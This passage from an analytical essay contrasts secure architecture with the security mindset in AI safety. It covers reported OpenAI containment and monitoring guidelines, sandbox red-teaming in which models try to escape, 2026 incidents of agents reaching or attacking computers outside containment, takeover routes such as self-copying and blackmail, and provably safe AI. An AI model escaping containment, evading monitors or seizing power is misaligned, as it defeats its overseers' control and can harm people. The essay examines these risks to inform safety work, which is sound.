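This is close to Coral's safety story, but she would object to the word "acceptably", as she objects to "enough", and ask for the facts that support it. The LessWrong page *security mindset* sets a similar standard for arguments that a system is secure. They should have as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and end in a meaningful guarantee. The page adds that building such an argument takes a different mindset from finding holes, so a company might be good at attacking its own systems and still be unable to explain why they are safe. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

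According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three parts:

- *Alignment training* changes the model. Developers should avoid rewarding it for exploiting its tests, use people and AI agents to clean up the training data, and penalise attempts to cheat.
- *Containment* limits what the model can reach. Developers should test their sandboxes against models taken from the training run itself, and also test every service a model could touch, such as a store of saved web pages.
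- *Monitoring* is meant to catch what gets past the other two. A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert somebody on call and pause the run before it causes harm.

Containment is a straightforward example of secure architecture. The security mindset shows in several details rather than in a part of its own. The Indian Express reports that developers should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, so they don't have to assume that no agent or careless employee will edit them. The automated graders that score a model shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to evade the monitors that read that reasoning. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a rule that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, which, like the approved list, protects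 people even when the operator is asleep.

IT之家 also explains that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the training would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. Coral warned that an adviser who has to win an argument each time soon uses up their goodwill. A veto solves that problem, at least in theory, but it doesn't ensure that the people holding it can recognise a false assumption. If the safety case leaves one out, they may all miss it.

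By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and says that the Hugging Face incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone. But during training, when OpenAI can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, it depends heavily on sandboxes, virtual machines and a network with no live Internet access. It isolates the model much as Qubes isolates a suspicious attachment.

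Several layers of defence add more safety if each can protect people without the others. Coral prefers a safety story in which any one of several defences would be enough. If three independent defences each work 90% of the time, safety fails 0.1% of the time when any one is enough and about 27% of the time when all three are needed. OpenAI's arrangement is probably somewhere in between. Monitoring works better if a model's reasoning shows what it is doing, which depends partly on how OpenAI trained it. Investigators can rely on their records only if the model can't reach and change them.

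OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the Internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This seems to conflict directly with Yudkowsky's rule that nobody should run a search that would hurt them if it found something. A successful search for an escape route may itself be an escape, unless the model stops and reports what it found. Stopping and reporting requires some of the alignment that OpenAI says it can't yet rely on.

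The case for testing is also strong. The sandbox has to hold against models like these, and human testers may miss holes that the models would find. OpenAI's September guidelines required a safety analysis before such tests of its sandboxes. A developer could reduce the danger further by testing one wall at a time with the others still in place, but the test's safety would still depend on those other walls.

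### Agreement and difference

Yudkowsky and Foresight agree that security shouldn't be an "arm-wrestling contest" with an attacker and that it has to be part of a design from the start. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro argued that security isn't a separable concern.

They disagree, however, about how much extra work security takes. Miller and his colleagues thought much of the security would come from ordinary good programming, while Coral expects years of extra work. Both could be right if capabilities reduce the extra work without eliminating it, but even a small amount matters if Foresight's 3% rule is even roughly correct.

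Their main disagreement appears in another exchange below MIRI's second dialogue. A reader cited Coral's remark that an attacker's intelligence doesn't matter if a system has no way to misbehave, and wondered why nobody treated it as a serious plan. The reader thought someone would probably build a hostile AI and connect it to the Internet sooner or later. The reader concluded that a person with the security mindset should stop assuming that AIs will be friendly, and make critical systems simple enough to prove secure. This conclusion, which the reader reached from Yudkowsky's own text, is very close to Foresight's plan.

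Another reader replied that any reasonable project would need strong security against leaks, but asked how people could get good long-term outcomes without alignment. Keeping one project's AI from leaking wouldn't stop another group from independently discovering how to build one. The first reader answered that proving Internet services free of exploitable bugs would improve defences without anyone having to build an advanced AI first.

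Yudkowsky and Foresight were working on different problems. Yudkowsky's rule is about what to build. If an AI would hurt people once it became powerful enough, he regards it as "in some sense trying to hurt you" already, and wants its designers to build something else. Foresight assumes a world that already contains many agents with opposed aims, and tries to limit what they can do to one another. A company could follow both by refusing to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky describes and securing its computers in case somebody else builds one.

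The two approaches conflict when a developer doesn't know an AI's aims but has boundaries that look strong. Foresight's approach allows the developer to run the AI if the boundaries really are secure and no single system can dominate the others. Yudkowsky would treat the boundaries as a backup and wouldn't run the AI if they were the main reason to think it safe. For a purchasing agent with $500 a day, Foresight's answer seems clearly right, since a failure would cost little and the company could try again. Yudkowsky's answer becomes stronger as the potential damage grows and as the AI gets better at finding flaws in boundaries.

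Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass humans. The limits could change as safeguards improve. Altman and Brockman warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Keeping AI within such limits would avoid, as Yudkowsky wants, a contest that people might lose, and would give boundaries and monitors a better chance of working.

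But it would also make safety depend on measuring capability correctly, and Yudkowsky's rule is that a design should be safe whatever the true value is. Anews says OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and proposes perplexity as one of the measures for setting it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to find a hole in a sandbox, particularly if one has had much more practice solving problems for a reward.

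## Arguments about AI strategy that confuse the two

OpenAI's proposals separate the boundaries around a model from the question of which models to build. Shorter arguments about AI strategy often blur the two. They start with one meaning of "security" and end with the other, so their conclusions don't follow from their premises. All five arguments below are at least partly reconstructed, since nobody quoted here makes any of them in exactly this form.

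### Secure software and safe AI

1. AGIs would be able to attack computers at least as well as today's attackers.
2. A world that is safe against AGI must therefore also be safe against cyberattack.
3. So if people make software secure, the world will be safe against AGI.

The first two steps come from Peterson and colleagues. The third treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Peterson and colleagues also write that a world safe against advanced nanotechnology would already be safe against biological attack, because nanotechnology could do everything biotechnology can. Concluding from this that a good vaccine programme protects people against nanotechnology would be the same error as in the third step.

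Peterson and colleagues call secure computing a prerequisite, and Duettmann says that any desirable future will rely on it. But one heading in the 2017 paper comes close to the third step: a formally secure system "would remain safe not only under cyber attack but also under AGI". "Safe" here refers to the software, though a reader could easily take it to mean the people who depend on it.

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* discusses the dangers that would remain if people achieved computer security. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how an AI that had broken into insecure computers might gain power. The AI could run millions of copies of itself on them, or use the stolen computing power to become more intelligent. It could also invent weapons or profitable technologies, manipulate world leaders with blackmail or promises, or have people under its control use weapons of mass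 destruction. Secure software would make the first two much harder, although an AI that earned money could rent computers instead. It would do less to prevent the others.

The argument would hold only if every route from AI to catastrophe involved breaking into software that people could have secured. Ord's list makes this hard to believe. The weaker conclusion that secure software closes some of the routes is reasonable. But closing two of five equally likely routes would cut the risk by 40% only if the AI chose its route without checking which were open, and an AI that searches for whatever works would try the other three.

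The second step also needs care, because the world could be safe from AGI even with today's bad software if nobody ever builds an AGI. Peterson and colleagues assume instead that knowledge of how to build AGIs will spread and that somebody will release one. On that assumption, the second step is plausible.

People have good reasons to secure software in any case. Peterson and colleagues' most urgent recommendation was to rebuild the American electricity grid's software with capabilities. They cite estimates from the insurer Lloyd's that an attack on the grid, even one that didn't involve AGI, could cost up to $1 trillion.

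### Whether secure computing is pointless

This argument is a reconstruction from Arbital's pessimism about containing a superintelligence:

1. People with the security mindset expect a smarter opponent to find assumptions that a designer has missed.
2. A superintelligence would be smarter than any designer.
3. Every secure system depends on assumptions.
4. So every secure system would fail against a superintelligence, and there is no point in building one.

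The first premise describes a habit of looking for false assumptions, which doesn't imply that every design contains one. In the argument, "security" first means a way of doubting a particular design, then a property that no design could have. But Coral, who has the security mindset, says that an attacker's intelligence makes no difference if the system has no bad states.

Part of the argument's appeal may come from physical security, where enough force will break any wall. Software boundaries can work differently, because a program without a reference to a file gets no closer to it by trying harder. It has to find another way in, such as a hardware fault or a gullible employee. The flaws that seL4's developers found outside their proofs suggest that most complete systems have another way in. But nobody could get this evidence from the security mindset alone, without examining actual systems.

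Even if every system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, secure computing could still be useful. Suppose 100 AI systems try to break into an electricity grid and only five find the remaining flaw, so the defence stops the other 95. Stopping those 95 is very valuable if each successful attack causes a blackout, but nearly worthless if one success is enough to end civilisation. The argument against secure computing therefore also depends on the premise that only attacks by a superintelligence matter, which is false today because much weaker systems already find serious flaws.

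Peterson and colleagues accept that perfect security may be unattainable and hope for adequate security. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the security mindset, but their conclusion is the opposite of the reconstructed argument's. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, cite Schneier's essay in calling for AIs, computers, machines and institutions that stay safe even against hostile AGIs. They expect such AGIs to find the vulnerabilities in any system that has no proof of safety, so they want to build systems that have one.

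### How many AI projects there should be

Some people think that taking security seriously favours many AI systems with different owners. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*, a podcast episode, Duettmann moves from the design of seL4 to the advantages of decentralised AI development. She says that dividing a system into parts with limited access lets engineers verify each part and build something secure from the bottom up. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

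1. A system is more secure if its parts are separate and have limited permissions.
2. Decentralised development keeps AI systems separate, under many owners.
3. So decentralised development is more secure.

In the first premise, the parts are programs on a computer, and one kernel enforces the limits on all of them. In the second, the parts are companies and governments, which have no equivalent enforcer. One company could own every AI in the world and give each only the permissions it needs, while a thousand companies could each run an AI with access to everything. The argument must also assume that something will enforce rules between owners as reliably as seL4 does between programs. Foresight hopes that secure computing and good institutions will do this.

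When the host asked whether modern machine learning systems can be divided up this way, Duettmann said she isn't technical in that field and didn't know. Engineers divided seL4's programs on purpose, but nobody has shown how to divide a trained network into parts that engineers could check one by one.

Duettmann's better argument is that more people looking at a technology will find more of its flaws. She says many AI companies discovered some of their worst flaws only after releasing their products. This supports giving many people access for testing, but a single owner could also give them that access. The argument also assumes that people can survive the flaws they discover after release. Duettmann concedes that wide access could let far more people develop dangerous technologies at lower cost, and that nobody knows whether AI will favour attackers in the short run.

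Her first objection to a single dominant project is that it would permanently fix one set of values, although societies have progressed by letting different groups try different ways of living. This worry has little to do with security and doesn't depend on any view about kernels.

The opposite argument favours a few careful projects. A reader of MIRI's second dialogue supplied most of its premises:

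1. Careless work is always faster than careful work.
2. Several competitors are trying to build AI.
3. Some of them believe that whoever is first will have unassailable dominance.
4. The competitors differ in how much they worry about the damage an unfriendly AI could do.
5. So the first AI will probably be insecure.

The reader meant that the AI's friendliness wouldn't be robust, so "insecure" here describes what the AI wants, not whether an outsider could break into it. The reader also didn't say how many projects there should be. Concluding that "there should be only a few" would require assuming that careful people would run those few, everybody else would stay out, and the owners wouldn't abuse their position.

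MIRI's dialogue gives reasons to doubt the first of these. Amber considers persuading investors to fund a safer rival to Mr Topaz. Coral replies that they would probably put another Mr Topaz in charge. The original Mr Topaz might then rush his product to market, which could cut his chance of making it secure by a factor of ten. The rival would also make it harder for a careful company to reach the market first. But Coral also suggests a new project under somebody whose security mindset Schneier would vouch for. Her concern is who leads a project, so it doesn't settle how many projects there should be.

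A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on other beliefs. Suppose each project has a chance *p* of irreversibly losing control of its AI. Suppose also that the chance of somebody abusing their power is 20% with one dominant project and 5% with ten. If all these events are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ(1 − *a*),

where *n* is the number of projects and *a* is the chance of abuse.

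| Chance of losing control, per project | One project | Ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| 2% | 21.6% | 22.4% |
| 5% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Ten projects are safer in the first row and much more dangerous in the last. Foresight would object that nine AIs might contain the tenth. Yudkowsky would think 5% far too low, and would expect the ten AIs to cooperate against people. The right number of projects depends on how hard alignment is, how quickly a leading AI would pull ahead, and how much people trust its owner. The security mindset may help people notice that they have assumed an answer to one of these questions, but it isn't enough to answer them.

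### From a proved kernel to a proved AI

1. People have proved that the seL4 kernel is secure.
2. A valid proof holds however intelligent the attacker is.
3. An AI is also a piece of software.
4. So people can prove that an AI is safe.

In the first premise, "secure" means that programs can't do certain things to the data on a computer, while "safe" in the conclusion means that people don't come to harm. The software is also very different, since engineers wrote seL4 so that they could verify it, but training produces a neural network whose workings nobody designed.

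This crude argument is a reconstruction, and the main supporters of provably safe AI don't make it. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are far too messy to verify easily, so they don't expect the powerful systems that people eventually use to be neural networks. They would proceed as follows:

1. Neural networks discover useful knowledge and methods.
2. People, with help from AI, write a precise specification of what a program may do.
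3. AI tools turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code, either by writing it directly or by studying a network's internal workings and extracting its methods.
4. AI tools also find a proof that the code meets the specification, and the code carries this proof with it.
5. Computer chips and other hardware check the proof and refuse to run code without one.

The last step is secure architecture on an enormous scale. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who want to use an AGI to create and spread a deadly virus. The design program wouldn't produce a virus without a proof that it was harmless, the DNA synthesis machine wouldn't make one, and the drones wouldn't take off to spread it. These restrictions would apply regardless of any instructions from the AGI or its owner.

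People wouldn't have to understand the proofs, because a short program can easily check a proof even when finding it is extremely hard. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker of about 300 lines. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to get better at finding proofs, partly by dividing them into smaller ones. A proof 40 binary symbols long has 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols have only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, or about 2.1 million. They report that AI could prove 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022, though these figures are now old.

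Even with better proof search, people still have to decide what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore suggest starting with properties that are easy to specify, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This property doesn't rule out a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password, because the thief then has valid credentials.

Their title calls this the only path to controllable AGI. They argue from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find.

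This is right for a completely described finite machine, since one could in principle check every state. But even a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ states, so a proof might exist but be too long to find. Failing to find one wouldn't show that the machine was unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without a proof. They object that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. So their argument supports proof as the only path to a guarantee, which is a narrower claim than the title's.

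*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. Each has a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof that the AI never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it does.

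Any such guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose that the verifier proves a chance of harm of at most *ε*, and that the model is wrong by at most *δ* about the probability of any event. Then

actual chance of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 1%, the real-world guarantee is only about 1%, 10,000 times weaker than the proven one. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to overestimate danger where feasible. This would remove the problem for the dangers the model covers, but somebody still has to think of those dangers.

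Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of an assumption that fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, engineers might conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles. But other drivers may learn that such cars are cautious and start driving more aggressively around them, so the old figures no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues use this to argue against relying on testing alone. Verification would go wrong in the same way if its model of traffic left out the change in other drivers' behavior. They therefore recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and having a backup that can bring the car to a safe state.

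They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4%. The example supports using theory as well as trial and error, but unlike a bridge, an AI might search for weaknesses its designers overlooked.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's earlier doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. He thought a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also suspected that any AGI with provably stable goals would need an impossible amount of computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer the first doubt by allowing for several world models and for monitoring. The second is a serious problem for a proof about everything an AGI might do, but a much smaller one for a proof that a program can't open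 a particular file.

The early experiments in automatically verifying LionsOS components and *CaMeLoT*'s checks on agents' plans, both reported in 2026, are at this more modest end. Neither proves that the AI itself is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated partial successes like these and thought they would be useful even if the larger programme failed.

The crude argument therefore needs at least four more premises: that people can specify the harms they care about, that they can model the world well enough to predict those harms, that capable AIs can be verifiable code or can at least prove that what they propose to do is safe, and that the owners of powerful hardware will make it block everything else. Tegmark and Omohundro would enforce the last with a compulsory global standard, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. $50 trillion was almost half of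 world output in 2023. Foresight, however, doubts that people will voluntarily pay even 3% extra for secure software.

### What people learned from the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches in Anthropic's tests can support two conclusions about what developers should have done. Both of these versions are reconstructions:

- The agents reached computers that their developers had meant to keep out of reach. This was a security failure, so developers need better containment.
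- The agents attacked computers that they should have left alone. This was a security failure, so developers shouldn't have trained them.

"Security failure" means a hole in a boundary in the first argument and a false belief about how the agents would behave in the second. This kind of incident happens only when there is both an attempt and an open route, so closing the hole or correcting the belief might have prevented it.

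Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times and it escapes containment in ten runs. The agent might have tried to escape in 100 runs and been stopped in 90, or tried in only ten and never been stopped. The number of incidents is the same, but in the first case the agent often tries to escape, and in the second the containment hardly works. The developer could tell which happened by counting the blocked attempts, provided the records are complete.

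If a model attacks a real company because somebody misconfigured a security test, it may have believed it was doing its assigned task. Such an attack is stronger evidence of a badly prepared test than of a harmful aim. An attack that an agent made on an outside company on its own initiative would reveal more about its training.

After the attack, OpenAI asked developers for better training and monitoring as well as containment. On 30 November, its leaders also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Under this proposal, developers may keep training models, but should not train ones that people can't monitor reliably.

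Arbital's rule that an escape attempt should astonish the designers supports a different response, because it applies even if the boundary held. An attempt is a good reason to stop and investigate. It doesn't by itself show that the training was a mistake from the start, because the designers may have had good evidence at the time that the system wouldn't try to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares had a stronger reason to oppose building superintelligence, but they published it in 2025, before these incidents.

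Better containment is enough only if boundaries can keep up with the next generation of agents and the agents can't do serious harm through the channels people leave open for them. People who conclude that nobody should train such agents have to believe that developers can't correct the behaviour in time and that a later failure could be irreversible. The 2026 incidents were bad but recoverable, so they are some evidence that developers can learn from failures at this level of capability, but weak evidence about much more capable systems.

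### Questions to ask about "security"

A few questions usually reveal which meaning somebody has in mind:

- What would count as a failure? If it is a program reaching something it has no permission to use, the subject is secure architecture. If it is a designer believing something false, the subject is the security mindset.
- What does the speaker want to change, the AI or what it can reach?
- Would the claim still be true if the AI wanted to do harm? A claim about secure architecture should survive this.
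- Would people still be safe if the boundary disappeared? If so, their safety comes from the AI itself.
- Does the claim protect computers, or the people who depend on them?

Peterson and colleagues quote Brockman telling a United States Senate subcommittee that the Internet's builders had treated security as an afterthought, and that companies such as Target were still suffering the consequences because hackers had exploited insecure communication protocols. This is a point about architecture, since outsiders got in and a better protocol would have helped however much they wanted to get in. Brockman then said that people working on AI should consider "safety, security, and ethics as early as possible". He names no failure or change here, so people who want stronger sandboxes and people who want to halt AI development altogether could both agree with him.
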